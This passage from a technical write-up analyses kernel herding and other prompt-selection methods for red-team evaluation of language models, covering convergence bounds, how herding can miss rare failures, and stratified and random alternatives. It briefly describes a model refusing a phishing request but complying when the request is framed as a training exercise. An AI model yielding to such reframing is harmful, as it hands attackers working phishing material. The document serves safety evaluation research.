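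Without a margin, the middle term still can't make $w$ longer, because the best prompt is at least as good as the average one. The squared length then grows by at most $R^2$ per pick, which gives the slower bound

$$\mathrm{MMD} \le \frac{R}{\sqrt{T}}.$$

### Why the margin vanishes

Bach and colleagues proved that no positive margin exists when the domain is a closed and bounded part of ordinary Euclidean space, the kernel is continuous, and the feature space has infinitely many dimensions. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who described the margin condition as "easy to check" and wrote that it holds whenever the kernel is characteristic and the target has some weight everywhere in the search domain. On a continuous domain, a characteristic kernel always needs infinitely many dimensions, so the condition fails in the setting they had in mind.

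A margin of $d$ means that every function of norm 1 in the relevant directions rises at least $d$ above its own average somewhere in the domain. An infinite-dimensional RKHS contains functions that oscillate very rapidly, and these have a large norm relative to the height of their peaks. Scaled to norm 1, such functions can have arbitrarily small peaks, so no positive $d$ works for all of them.

Bach and colleagues showed that when the list of features is finite, a margin exists under reasonable conditions, so the original proof works. The plain inner product of embeddings is one such case, but that kernel compares only mean vectors.

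### What the general theory supports

For a Gaussian kernel on a continuous domain, the general guarantee is that herding's MMD after $T$ picks is at most $\sqrt{2/T}$, or 0.063 for 500 picks. For 500 random draws, the root-mean-square MMD is at most $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045. The first figure is a limit that herding never exceeds and the second is a typical value, but the guarantee still gives no reason to expect herding to beat random draws.

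In experiments, herding usually does better than this. In Chen and colleagues' two-dimensional test, the reciprocal of the error grew linearly with $T$, as the fast $O(1/T)$ rate predicts. Bach and colleagues also saw the fast rate on the interval from 0 to 1 with an infinite-dimensional kernel, and said that neither their theory nor earlier theory could explain it.

*Acceleration of Frank-Wolfe Algorithms with Open-Loop Step-Sizes* (2022) later proved the rate for that case. When $T$ is a power of two, half the squared MMD is exactly $1/(24T^2)$, so the MMD is about $0.29/T$, the same as for evenly spaced points. The result is for one dimension, a uniform density and one particular kernel, and it's hard to see how it would extend to embeddings with hundreds of dimensions.

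Analyses of more general settings haven't established the fast rate for equal weights. Pronzato analysed herding and direct greedy minimisation of the MMD on a finite list of candidates. His bounds on the squared MMD fall as $(\log T)/T$, or as $1/T$ with an extra condition or different step sizes. For the MMD itself, they amount to roughly $1/\sqrt{T}$, which is slower than the fast rate. His numerical examples suggest that the bounds are too pessimistic, but he writes that the causes seem difficult to remove.

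*Sparse solutions of the kernel herding algorithm by improved gradient approximation* (2021) likewise gives $1/\sqrt{T}$ as the only guaranteed rate in an infinite-dimensional RKHS. *Conditional Counterfactual Mean Embeddings* (Anancharoenkij and Ponnoprat, 2026) does too, citing Bach and colleagues for the failure of the margin condition. Its bound also allows for an estimated target embedding by adding twice the distance between the estimated embedding and the true one. If a team estimates each prompt's mean similarity from a random 10,000 prompts of its pool, the estimated embedding would typically be within 0.01 of the true one, which would add at most 0.02 to the bound.

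Kernel thinning, the method that repeatedly halves the pool, has a stronger guarantee. In *Generalized Kernel Thinning*, Dwivedi and Mackey (2021) reduce $n$ points to $\sqrt{n}$. For kernels such as the Gaussian, the error is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$ up to logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-1/4}$ for a random subset of the same size. Because the selected set has $T = \sqrt{n}$ points, this is close to the $1/T$ rate that Chen and colleagues had claimed for herding. No method that outputs $\sqrt{n}$ points can have a better worst-case rate. Dwivedi and Mackey add that no other method was known to beat random sampling for the infinite-dimensional kernels they covered.

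The constants matter at realistic sizes. Suppose a team halves 64,000 prompts seven times to get 500. For any one fixed function $f$ in the RKHS, Dwivedi and Mackey's formula bounds the error of thinning by $0.022\,\|f\|$ with 90% probability. The bound for herding is $0.063\,\|f\|$, and it holds with certainty. Thinning's bound is about three times smaller, a much narrower gap than the difference in rates might suggest.

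### The margin in a finite pool

A team that chooses from a list of 100,000 prompts works with at most 100,000 feature vectors rather than a continuous domain. The pool's mean gives some weight to every vector, so it lies inside their convex hull with a positive margin, even with a Gaussian kernel. The fast bound therefore formally holds, but the rarest group of prompts limits how large the margin can be.

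Take three clusters with 79.9%, 20.0% and 0.1% of the pool. Similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The hull is an equilateral triangle with sides of length $\sqrt{2}$ and a height of about 1.22. The mean is very close to the side that joins the two large clusters. Its distance from that side is the rare cluster's share times the height:

$$d = 0.001 \times 1.22 \approx 0.0012.$$

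Putting this into the fast bound gives an MMD of at most $818/T$ after $T$ picks. At 500 picks the bound is 1.6, which is useless because no two points in the triangle are more than 1.41 apart. The fast bound becomes tighter than the slow bound only after about 330,000 picks, more than three times the size of the pool.

The margin is smaller in real pools, because most prompts differ at least slightly. With a Gaussian kernel and $n$ distinct embeddings, every prompt is a separate corner of the hull with a weight of only $1/n$. The margin is then at most $R/n$, and the fast bound becomes tighter than the slow one only after more than $n^2/4$ picks, or 2.5 billion for a pool of 100,000 prompts.

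Khanna, Hodgkinson and Mahoney (2021) also point out, in *Geometric Rates of Convergence for Kernel-based Sampling Algorithms*, that the margin for finite-dimensional kernels can be so close to zero that the slow bound is tighter. Bach and colleagues had already seen signs of this in an experiment with 100 binary variables, where line search was slower than ordinary herding although theory predicted it would be faster. They explained that when the margin is very small, the faster rate appears only after many more steps.

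Khanna and colleagues give a guarantee for herding with optimised weights that doesn't depend on the margin. If some weighted set of $r$ points reproduces the target exactly, the squared MMD shrinks by a constant factor with each pick. Such a set always exists for a finite pool, but for 100,000 distinct, equally weighted prompts, $r$ is 100,000. The guarantee is then, at best, that 500 picks reduce the squared MMD by about 0.5%. The result is useful mainly for a pool that a few dozen weighted prompts could closely approximate.

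These bounds are weak partly because of how they are proved, and herding can do much better. In the three-cluster example, the entries of $w$ record how many picks each cluster is owed. They always sum to zero, so the entry for the cluster that herding picks is never negative before the pick and is above −1 after it. Since the three entries sum to zero and all exceed −1, none can exceed 2, so the length of $w$ stays below $\sqrt{6}$. The MMD is therefore less than $2.5/T$, or 0.005 at 500 picks, compared with 1.6 from the fast bound.

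The same argument gives a bound of $m/T$ for $m$ mutually dissimilar clusters, however small the rarest one is. With 500 picks, this bound is useful for a pool with 20 clearly separate topics but not for one with thousands of unrelated topics.

*Herding as a Learning System with Edge-of-Chaos Dynamics* (2016) reports a related improvement, a 2014 variant of herding by Harvey and Samadi that keeps the length of $w$ below a constant times the square root of the number of features times a power of the logarithm of the number of possible inputs. For 384 features and 100,000 prompts, this bound is about 8,800 before the constant is included, which is too large to be useful at 500 picks either.

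The pool also limits how small the error can get. If its $n$ prompts are a random sample of real use, the MMD between pool and real use is typically up to $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 0.003 for 100,000 prompts and 0.03 for 1,000. When Bach and colleagues herded from a random sample of 1,000 points, every method eventually matched the sample, and the error against the true distribution stopped falling. Dwivedi and Mackey cite a result that any method that sees only $n$ random points has a worst-case error of at least order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

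For 500 prompts out of 100,000, this floor hardly matters. A bigger concern is that red-teaming pools often aren't random samples of real use. If testers or another model wrote the prompts, the gap between the pool and real use may not shrink as they write more. Pronzato's bounds have a separate term for a target that differs from the pool, equal to the smallest MMD to the target that any weighting of the candidates can reach. For example, if a tenth of the logged conversations are in Hindi and the pool is entirely in English, picking more prompts won't close the gap.

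### From the MMD to the failure rate

A team can check its selection without these convergence rates by computing the MMD directly. It is harder to determine how large an error in the failure rate a given MMD allows.

If $\mu_S$ is the mean embedding of the selected set, then for any $f$ in the RKHS

$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_p[f] - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t)\Big| = |\langle f,\ \mu_p - \mu_S\rangle| \le \|f\| \cdot \mathrm{MMD}.$$

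The last step applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, which says that an inner product is at most the product of the two norms. Chen and colleagues call the result the Koksma-Hlawka inequality, after a similar bound in numerical integration. If the MMD is 0.01 and the failure indicator has norm 2, the estimated failure rate is within 2 percentage points of the pool's.

No better bound is possible from these two quantities alone, because the error equals the bound when $f$ is proportional to $\mu_p - \mu_S$. In that case, the model fails most often where the selection has too few prompts.

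Failure indicators fit badly into this framework. Bae, Noh and Sutherland (2024), in *Generalized Coverage for More Robust Low-Budget Active Learning*, point out that with a continuous kernel and a 0-1 loss, the norm is infinite, and so is the bound. (They also repeat the $1/T$ rate, under what they call a "mild regularity condition", twelve years after the correction.) The reason for the infinite norm is another use of Cauchy-Schwarz. For a kernel with $k(x,x) = 1$,

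$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le \|f\|\,\sqrt{2 - 2k(x,y)}.$$

As $y$ moves towards $x$, the square root goes to zero, so any function with a finite norm is continuous. An indicator that jumps from 0 to 1 therefore doesn't have a finite norm.

On a finite pool of distinct embeddings, there are gaps between the prompts, and a smooth function can pass through all the zeros and ones. The smallest norm of such a function is $\sqrt{f^\top K^{-1} f}$, where $f$ is the list of outcomes and $K$ the table of similarities. It is finite but can be very large. For two prompts with similarity 0.99, one failing and one passing, it is about 7.1. Rearranging the inequality above gives a minimum norm for any pool that contains such a pair:

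| Similarity of two prompts with opposite outcomes | Norm is at least | Error bound if the MMD is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1 percentage point |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 2.2 points |
| 0.99 | 7.1 | 7.1 points |
| 0.999 | 22 | 22 points |
| 0.9999 | 71 | 71 points |

The norm also grows with the number of such pairs. For 100 pairs with similarity 0.99 within each pair and 0 between pairs, it is about 71. At an MMD of 0.01, the bound then allows an error of 71 percentage points, even though those 100 failures make up only 0.1% of a pool of 100,000. The estimate may still be accurate, but the MMD doesn't guarantee it.

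### When a model refuses one phrasing and answers its paraphrase

A model might refuse a request for a phishing email but write one when the user calls it a training exercise. If the two requests have similar embeddings, herding treats them as nearly interchangeable, even though the reply to one reveals little about the reply to the other.

Suppose 20% of the pool is about phishing and the model complies with half of those prompts, in no pattern that the embedding captures. A herded set of 500 contains about 100 phishing prompts. If the choice of phrasing is unrelated to the outcome, the model will comply with about 50 of them, give or take 5. The estimated compliance rate for phishing is therefore about as accurate as it would be with 100 random phishing prompts. Herding still helps by matching the pool's share of phishing prompts, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the compliance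 rate within that topic.

The phrasings that herding selects may also be related to whether the model refuses. Herding's first picks in a cluster tend to be near the middle, where average similarity is highest. If the model refuses the standard wordings there but answers the unusual ones at the edge, a topic that gets only four or five picks could appear safe. Because herding is deterministic, running the selection again would give the same prompts and the same error.

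Part of the problem comes from treating outcomes as 0 or 1. If $f$ is instead the elicitation probability, two paraphrases with similarity 0.99 and probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 require a norm of only 1.4. The team can still grade one reply per prompt, because the average of the 500 verdicts is an unbiased estimate of the average probability over those prompts. Sampling replies adds a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. Using probabilities doesn't help if the model almost always refuses one phrasing and almost always answers the other.

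The error of a random sample doesn't depend on the norm of $f$. With a true failure rate of 2%, 500 random prompts give a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, however irregular the failures are. Herding's general guarantee is weaker. Subtracting a constant from $f$ can reduce the norm without changing the error, but an indicator that takes both values still has a norm of at least 0.5 after the best choice of constant. Multiplying that by the guaranteed MMD of 0.063 gives an error bound of about 3 percentage points at best. The actual MMD of a herded set may well be much smaller than 0.063, but the norm may also be much larger than 0.5.

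Dwivedi and Mackey gave kernel thinning some of the same protection by adding a unique tag to each input and including the tags in the kernel, so that even near-identical prompts differ. The error still falls at the fast rate for functions in the RKHS, and it falls at nearly the same rate as for a random sample for any other bounded function, including a failure indicator. For 500 prompts out of 64,000, however, their formula guarantees only that the error is at most 86 percentage points, with 90% confidence. A random sample is the better choice for a team that wants a usable guarantee for an irregular failure indicator.

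## Why can a representative set miss rare failures?

Herding can miss a rare failure even when the kernel separates it perfectly from everything else, because leaving out a cluster with very little weight barely increases the MMD. A better embedding doesn't solve this problem, which is separate from the difficulty of estimating an average when failures are irregular.

### One failing prompt among 1,000

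Suppose a pool of 1,000 prompts has 799 in cluster A, 200 in cluster B and one in cluster C. Similarity is 1 within a cluster and 0 between clusters. The model fails only on the prompt in C, so the true failure rate is 0.1%.

Herding's running balance makes the choices easy to follow. At step $t$, it gives each cluster a shortfall:

$$\text{shortfall} = t \times (\text{cluster's share of the pool}) - (\text{picks from it so far}).$$

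Herding picks from the cluster with the largest shortfall. C's shortfall grows by only 0.001 per step. Meanwhile, every block of five picks takes four prompts from A and one from B, which is almost exactly their ratio in the pool. For 400 steps, one of the two large clusters is always ahead of C:

| Step | Picks so far (A, B, C) | Shortfall of A | Shortfall of B | Shortfall of C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
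| 396 | 316, 79, 0 | 0.404 | 0.200 | 0.396 | A |
| 397 | 317, 79, 0 | 0.203 | 0.400 | 0.397 | B |
| 398 | 317, 80, 0 | 1.002 | −0.400 | 0.398 | A |
| 399 | 318, 80, 0 | 0.801 | −0.200 | 0.399 | A |
| 400 | 319, 80, 0 | 0.600 | 0.000 | 0.400 | A |
| 401 | 320, 80, 0 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.401 | C |

Until step 401, every test passes and the estimated failure rate is 0%. The MMD gives no warning. With this kernel, its square is the sum of the squared differences between the clusters' shares of the pool and of the selection. After 400 picks, that is

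$$(0.799-0.8)^2 + (0.2-0.2)^2 + (0.001-0)^2 = 0.000002,$$

so the MMD is about 0.0014. It was already 0.0014 after the first five picks, when the selection had the same 4-to-1 mix. Adding C at step 401 raises the MMD to 0.0019, and the estimated failure rate jumps from 0% to 0.25%, two and a half times the true rate.

A random draw of 100 prompts without replacement would have included C with probability 10%, and a draw of 400 with probability 40%. Herding picks C 401st, so it misses C at both sizes. From 401 picks onwards, herding does better than random sampling because it is certain to have included C. A team that doesn't know about C can't tell whether its budget is large enough for herding to reach it.

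The threshold also depends on the sizes of the harmless clusters. Before each pick the shortfalls add up to 1, so with $m$ clusters the largest is at least $1/m$. Herding therefore can't pick from a cluster with share $\varepsilon$ before step $1/(m\varepsilon)$, which is step 334 in this pool. If the other 999 prompts instead formed 27 clusters of 37, herding would pick C at step 55. By then it would have taken two prompts from each of the other clusters, leaving each with a shortfall of 0.035, below C's 0.055. The estimated failure rate would then be 1.8%, or 18 times the true rate.

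Bae and colleagues criticise herding for a related reason. In their example, one cluster has 80% of the data and another has 20%, and herding takes its first two points from the larger cluster. If all points in a cluster have the same label, the second label adds no information. In the 1,000-prompt pool, 319 of the 320 picks from A repeat a result the team already has.

### Absolute and relative error

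The error bound from the previous section, the norm of $f$ times the MMD, holds throughout this example. The failure indicator $f$ is the kernel mound over C, which has norm 1, so the bound after 400 picks is 0.0014. The actual absolute error is $|0 - 0.001| = 0.001$, which is within the bound. The relative error is 100%, because the true rate is also 0.001.

0% is a fairly good estimate of the average. A random sample of 100 gives 0% nine times out of ten and 1% otherwise. Its estimate is correct on average, but its root-mean-square error is 0.3 percentage points, three times herding's error. Random sampling's only advantage here is that it might select C.

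Now suppose the developer deploys the model and users send a million queries drawn from the same distribution. The herded estimate is zero failures, but the expected number is 1,000. Even 5,000 queries would have a more than 99% chance of producing at least one failure. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that evaluation sets typically have hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. They write that developers have to account for the one-in-a-million query when a deployment will receive a million queries. They forecast rare failures by extrapolating from elicitation probabilities.

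Whether an absolute error of 0.1 percentage points matters depends on the harm. A team may tolerate 1,000 rude replies in a million, but it needs to know whether a model gives out a working recipe for a nerve agent 0.1% of the time or never.

### The limit from a clean random sample

If a team draws $n$ prompts independently at random and the failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper limit on the failure rate:

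$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call this approximation the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who reported operations without complications, and stated it for samples larger than 30.

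With 500 clean prompts the limit is 0.6%, which still allows up to 6,000 failures in a million queries. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same calculation to public safety benchmarks. A clean result on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, gives a limit of 0.57%. A model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would have a 59% chance of passing all 520. Reducing that chance below 5% takes about 2,995 prompts, and for a failure rate of 0.01% it takes about 30,000. Random sampling therefore takes many prompts to rule out rare failures, but the team can calculate how high the failure rate could still be.

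The limit applies only to the distribution the team drew its prompts from. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. The average embedding similarity was 0.19 among benchmark prompts and 0.055 between benchmark prompts and real queries, and the MMD also showed that the two sets differ. Without an assumption that links the two distributions, a benchmark result with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show how close the benchmarks are to real attacks, because Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks.

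Prompts built from the same template also tend to pass or fail together. Under Kaur's formula, 500 prompts are equivalent to about 147 independent ones if each template has 25 prompts and the correlation within templates is 0.1. This reduction matters when a team treats a templated pool as a sample of a wider set of attacks. It doesn't affect a limit on the failure rate of the pool itself if the team draws individual prompts from the pool at random.

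### Why herded prompts don't support it

The 95% confidence in the rule of three comes from drawing the test prompts at random. The rule needs no assumptions about the kernel, the embedding or the model, because a model with a failure rate above the rule's limit would rarely pass a random test. Herding doesn't draw at random. The pool and the kernel determine its picks, apart from how it breaks ties, so a model that passes those 500 prompts will pass them every time, however often it fails on others.

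In the extreme case, a model could pass on the 500 herded prompts and fail on the other 99,500. The rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.6% on the failure rate, when the true rate is 99.5%. More plausibly, all 500 could pass while 5% of the pool fails, because herding favours typical wordings, which a developer is most likely to have trained the model to refuse. If the 500 prompts were chosen at random instead, the chance of all of them passing at that failure rate would be less than one in a billion.

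A team that knew the indicator's norm could use the norm-times-MMD bound instead of the rule of three, but real teams don't know it. In the 1,000-prompt example, if the norm were known to be 1, 400 herded prompts with no failures would show that the failure rate is at most 0.14%. For 400 random prompts with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.75%.

Owen (2025) describes the same difficulty in *Error estimation for quasi-Monte Carlo*. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods estimate averages using evenly spread deterministic points, which can be much more accurate than random ones, but the error bound contains a norm that is usually very hard to evaluate. For random sampling, the corresponding unknown is the standard deviation of $f$, which can be estimated from the sample itself and never exceeds 0.5 when $f$ is an indicator. Owen adds that when safety is at stake, the error must be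 small and we must also know that it is small.

### Restoring the guarantee

A team can keep much of herding's balance by dividing the pool into groups, or strata, and drawing at random within each. For example, it might cluster the embeddings and draw prompts from each cluster in proportion to its size. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) treats this proportional allocation as the standard choice, because better allocations require knowing how much outcomes vary within each stratum, and estimating that takes many labels.

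Stratifying in this way preserves the rule of three. Let stratum $i$ have share $w_i$ of the pool and failure rate $\theta_i$, and let $\theta$ be the overall rate. If the team draws exactly $n w_i$ random prompts from each stratum, the chance that all of them pass is

$$\prod_i (1-\theta_i)^{n w_i} \;\le\; \Big(1 - \sum_i w_i\theta_i\Big)^n = (1-\theta)^n,$$

because a weighted geometric mean never exceeds the corresponding arithmetic mean. A clean stratified sample therefore justifies at least the same upper limit as a clean random sample. The inequality also means that stratifying never lowers the chance of finding a failure. Zhou, Poon and colleagues (2025), in *PSALM*, cite proofs of this result for ordinary software testing and extend it to tests that compare a program's outputs on related inputs.

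Stratified sampling often finds only slightly more failures than simple random sampling. Suppose a stratum holds 0.2% of the pool, so a budget of 500 prompts gives it one. If the model fails on the whole stratum and nowhere else, a stratified sample always finds the failure, and a simple random sample finds it 63% of the time. If the model fails on only half the stratum, the figures are 50% and 39%. *STADS* (2018) describes early experiments in which sampling from every part of a program's input range found only slightly more errors than random testing.

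Stratifying doesn't help with the single prompt in C. With 100 picks, C's proportional allocation is 0.1 of a prompt. Rounding that down to zero excludes C, as herding does, and invalidates the guarantee. The team could instead merge C with B and draw 20 prompts from the combined 201, but the prompt in C would then have about a 10% chance of being included, the same as with simple random sampling.

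A simpler option is a random holdout, in which the team herds most of its prompts and draws the rest at random from the full pool. If it herds 400 and draws 100, and the random prompts produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3%, compared with 0.6% for 500 random prompts. With 250 of each, the limit is 1.2%. The herded results don't tighten the limit, though they can still improve the estimate of the average or reveal failures.

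Quasi-Monte Carlo researchers often randomise their point sets, repeat the calculation several times, and estimate the error from the spread of the results. Owen explains that, with a fixed budget, more repetitions give a better error estimate but leave fewer points for each. A team could imitate this by splitting its pool of prompts at random into ten parts and herding separately from each. Unlike randomised quasi-Monte Carlo, however, herding from a random part generally doesn't give every region its correct chance of selection.

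In the 1,000-prompt example, C would fall in one of the ten parts and make up 1% of that part's prompts. With three clusters in that part, herding couldn't pick C before step 34. If the team took ten prompts from each part, all ten estimates would be 0%, so the estimated error would be zero even though the team had missed the failure.

Random sampling can also favour likely failures if the team knows the selection probabilities and corrects for them. Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2021), in *Operation is the hardest teacher*, point out that a representative sample of a highly accurate classifier's inputs consists mostly of passes. Their method selects most inputs using signs of likely error, such as low confidence, and the rest uniformly at random, then reweights the results to keep the accuracy estimate unbiased. In their experiments, it found 5 to 30 times as many errors as existing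 sampling methods, with similar precision.

### When herding does better than random sampling

Herding's main advantage over random sampling is that it avoids leaving gaps by chance. Suppose a pool has 20 equally common, clearly separate topics, and the team can grade 60 prompts. Herding takes three from each topic. A random sample has a 4.6% chance of missing any given topic, so on average it misses about one of the 20. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 500 random prompts, a missed topic is extremely unlikely, though the number per topic would still typically vary by about 5 around an average of 25.

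How much this balance improves the estimated failure rate depends on where the failures are. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026) uses a standard formula that splits the total variance of an outcome in two:

$$\sigma^2 = \underbrace{\sum_i w_i \sigma_i^2}_{\text{within groups}} + \underbrace{\sum_i w_i(\theta_i - \theta)^2}_{\text{between groups}}.$$

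Proportional stratification removes the second part from the sampling error. Herding does too when its counts match the topics' shares, and its error is then similar to that of a stratified sample if its choices within a topic are unrelated to the outcome. For 60 prompts, 20 topics and an overall failure rate of 10%, the typical errors are:

| Where the model fails | Random sample | Herded set |
|---|---|---|
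| On every prompt in two topics | 3.9 points | 0 |
| On half the prompts in four topics | 3.9 points | 2.9 points |
| On a tenth of the prompts in every topic | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |

Experiments with stratified sampling show a similar range. Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, estimated an image classifier's accuracy with about a tenth as many labels as simple random sampling needed on one dataset, about a fifth as many on another, and no fewer on a third dataset. The best results came from strata based on predictions of the classifier's performance, not just on what the images looked like. An embedding that captures a prompt's topic but not its difficulty would probably save fewer labels.

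Three conditions therefore favour herding:

- **Frequency.** The regions where the model fails should be large enough for their proportional share of the budget to be several prompts. With 500 prompts, a region with 0.2% of the pool is due only one, and a region with 2% is due ten.
- **Smoothness.** The failure rate should change gradually across the embedding space, or at least differ clearly between topics.
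- **Budget.** The budget should be large enough to cover the regions that matter, but small enough for chance imbalances in a random sample to be a serious source of error.

Results for other evenly spread point sets suggest that the advantage over random sampling can disappear quickly when the function is less smooth than the kernel assumes. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2016), in *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings*, showed that a kernel method can still converge in this case, but more slowly. In one of their settings, an error that would fall as $1/n$ falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, the rate for random sampling, if the function has half the assumed smoothness.

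For functions with a sudden jump, the error also depends on the number of dimensions. *Quasi-Monte Carlo for discontinuous integrands with singularities along the boundary* (He, 2017) gives an error for randomised, evenly spread points that falls roughly as $n^{-1/2-1/(4d-2)}$ in $d$ dimensions. In two dimensions this is $n^{-0.67}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for random sampling. In 384 dimensions, the error at $n = 500$ is only about 0.4% lower than with random sampling, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. Herding's gain could be larger, because it is a different method and real prompts may occupy far fewer dimensions than their embeddings have.

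## Which other selection rules reach thinly populated regions?

Herding picks the one failing prompt in the 1,000-prompt pool at step 401, because it picks from each region in proportion to its share of the pool. Facility location, greedy k-centre and determinantal point processes depend much less on how crowded a region is, and all three can reach that prompt within three picks. Herding can reach it in six if someone raises the prompt's weight. However, rules that favour rare prompts also favour ones that are useless as tests.

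### Facility location

Planners use facility location to decide where to build warehouses so that every customer has one nearby. In prompt selection, the pool prompts are the customers and the selected prompts are the warehouses. The objective adds up each pool prompt's similarity to its nearest selected prompt:

$$F(S) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{x \in S} k(y_i, x).$$

Finding the best set exactly is too slow for large pools, so the usual method is greedy and adds whichever prompt raises $F$ most. In the example pool, with 799 prompts in A, 200 in B and one in C, the picks are:

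| Pick | Gain from an A prompt | Gain from a B prompt | Gain from C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 799 | 200 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 0 | 200 | 1 | B |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |

Once the set contains one A prompt, every other A prompt has a perfect representative, so a second one adds nothing. After the third pick all gains are zero, so a team with a larger budget has to choose the remaining prompts some other way.

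Facility location is submodular, which means that adding a prompt to a set never raises $F$ by more than adding it to a smaller set inside that one. If $b_i$ is the similarity between $y_i$ and its nearest selected prompt, a new prompt $x$ adds $\max(k(y_i,x) - b_i,\, 0)$ for that $y_i$. This gain cannot increase as the set grows, because $b_i$ never falls. When similarities are non-negative, submodularity guarantees that the greedy set reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest $F$ possible at that size. A set can meet this guarantee without covering rare prompts, since one with only A and B prompts already scores 999 out of 1,000.

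C comes third only because the toy kernel treats A as uniform. Suppose A consists of 17 topics with 47 prompts each, and the similarity between topics is 0.9. After the first pick from A, a prompt from each new topic adds $47 \times 0.1 = 4.7$, while C still adds 1. The greedy rule then picks C 19th, after one prompt from B and one from each of the 17 topics. A lone prompt can never add more than 1, so any group whose combined improvement is larger comes first.

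Real embeddings cause another problem. *Coresets Before Score Sets* reports that with a full table of cosine similarities, the first few picks capture nearly all of $F$, and later gains fall by several orders of magnitude. To fix this, the paper keeps only the largest similarities in each row, in proportion to $n/m$ for $m$ picks from $n$ prompts. For 500 picks from 100,000 prompts, that might mean 200 per row, which also reduces the table from 10 billion entries to 20 million. Keeping too few makes all candidates look equally good, so the order becomes largely arbitrary. The paper tunes the number using other models' scores, which a team with a new prompt pool may not have.

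### MaxHerding

Bae and colleagues arrived at the same objective while choosing which images to label for a classifier. They call $F(S)/n$ "generalized coverage" and its greedy maximisation MaxHerding. The objective comes from a bound on the error of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest labelled example. If a team predicted every pool prompt's outcome from the nearest tested prompt, the bound would be

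$$\text{share predicted wrongly} \;\le\; \Big(1 - \frac{F(S)}{n}\Big) + \mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\max_{x:\, f(x) \ne f(y)} k(x,y)\Big].$$

If the test set covers A and B but not C, the first term is 0.001 and the second is zero. The bound is exact here because C is the only prompt predicted wrongly. The second term is large when the model refuses one phrasing but answers a close paraphrase, and choosing more prompts doesn't reduce it.

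Bae and colleagues also showed that MaxHerding's gain has the same form as the herding score, but with a modified similarity that counts only the improvement over the nearest selected point. Ordinary herding adds up similarities to all the selected points. In the 80/20 example where herding takes its first two points from the larger cluster, MaxHerding takes its second point from near the middle of the smaller cluster.

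The experiments date from 2024 and concern image classification. On four standard datasets, Bae and colleagues labelled as many images per round as there were classes. Kernel herding produced more accurate classifiers than rules based on model uncertainty, and MaxHerding did better still. In a later comparison, *Uncertainty Herding* found that MaxHerding raised accuracy over random choice by 2.1 to 10.6 percentage points at low budgets. At high budgets, the difference ranged from −2.2 to +1.0 points. These results measure how much a classifier learns from its labels, which is only loosely related to finding failures in a finished language model, but they suggest that coverage helps most when there are few picks for each region.

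### Greedy k-centre and determinantal point processes

Greedy k-centre always picks the prompt farthest from everything already selected:

$$x_{T+1} = \arg\max_x \; \min_{s \in S} d(x, s).$$

The distance between two prompts' kernel features, $d(x,s) = \sqrt{2 - 2k(x,s)}$, is 0 if the prompts share a cluster and $\sqrt{2}$ if they don't. After a first pick from A, all 200 B prompts and C are tied for the second pick. The third pick comes from whichever cluster is left, so C is picked second or third however the program breaks ties.

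The rule guarantees that the largest distance from any pool prompt to its nearest selected prompt is at most twice the smallest value that any set of the same size could achieve. C therefore can't be far from the selection if some set of that size has a prompt close to every pool prompt. A nearby test prompt may still have a different outcome.

A determinantal point process draws a random set and makes sets of dissimilar prompts more likely. For a set of fixed size $m$,

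$$P(S) = \frac{\det K_S}{\sum_{|S'|=m} \det K_{S'}},$$

where $K_S$ is the table of similarities within $S$. For two prompts with similarity $s$, the determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 0 for duplicates and 1 for unrelated prompts. In general it is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the prompts' feature vectors.

In the example pool, any set with two prompts from one cluster has a determinant of zero. A set of three must therefore contain one prompt from each cluster, including C. For sets of two, 159,800 pairs combine A and B and 999 include C, so the chance of drawing C is 0.62%, about three times the 0.2% for a random pair. The gain comes mostly from excluding repeats, so it is small until the large clusters have no prompts left that differ from those already chosen.

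Drawing at random lets the team compute each prompt's chance of selection and use it to correct its estimate of the average. This advantage is lost in many applications, which use a greedy version that always adds the prompt giving the largest determinant. The kernel also limits the size of the set. With plain inner products of 384-number embeddings, every set of more than 384 prompts has a determinant of zero, so a team that wants 500 needs a different kernel, such as the Gaussian.

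### Rare attacks and random strings

Suppose the example pool also contains 100 garbled strings, each unrelated to everything else. Facility location picks A and B first. The 100 strings and C then each add exactly 1, so it selects them as picks 3 to 103 in an order that depends only on how it breaks ties, and reaches C 53rd on average. Greedy k-centre has the same problem. Herding selects one of these 101 prompts only about once in every eleven picks, but it would typically need hundreds of picks to reach C.

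In a real embedding space, garbled text may well be farther from ordinary requests than a rare but meaningful attack is, so k-centre would pick the garbled text first. Shao and colleagues illustrate this problem with dog photographs. In their example, selecting for diversity alone picks too many images from the edge of the dataset and leaves much of the rest uncovered.

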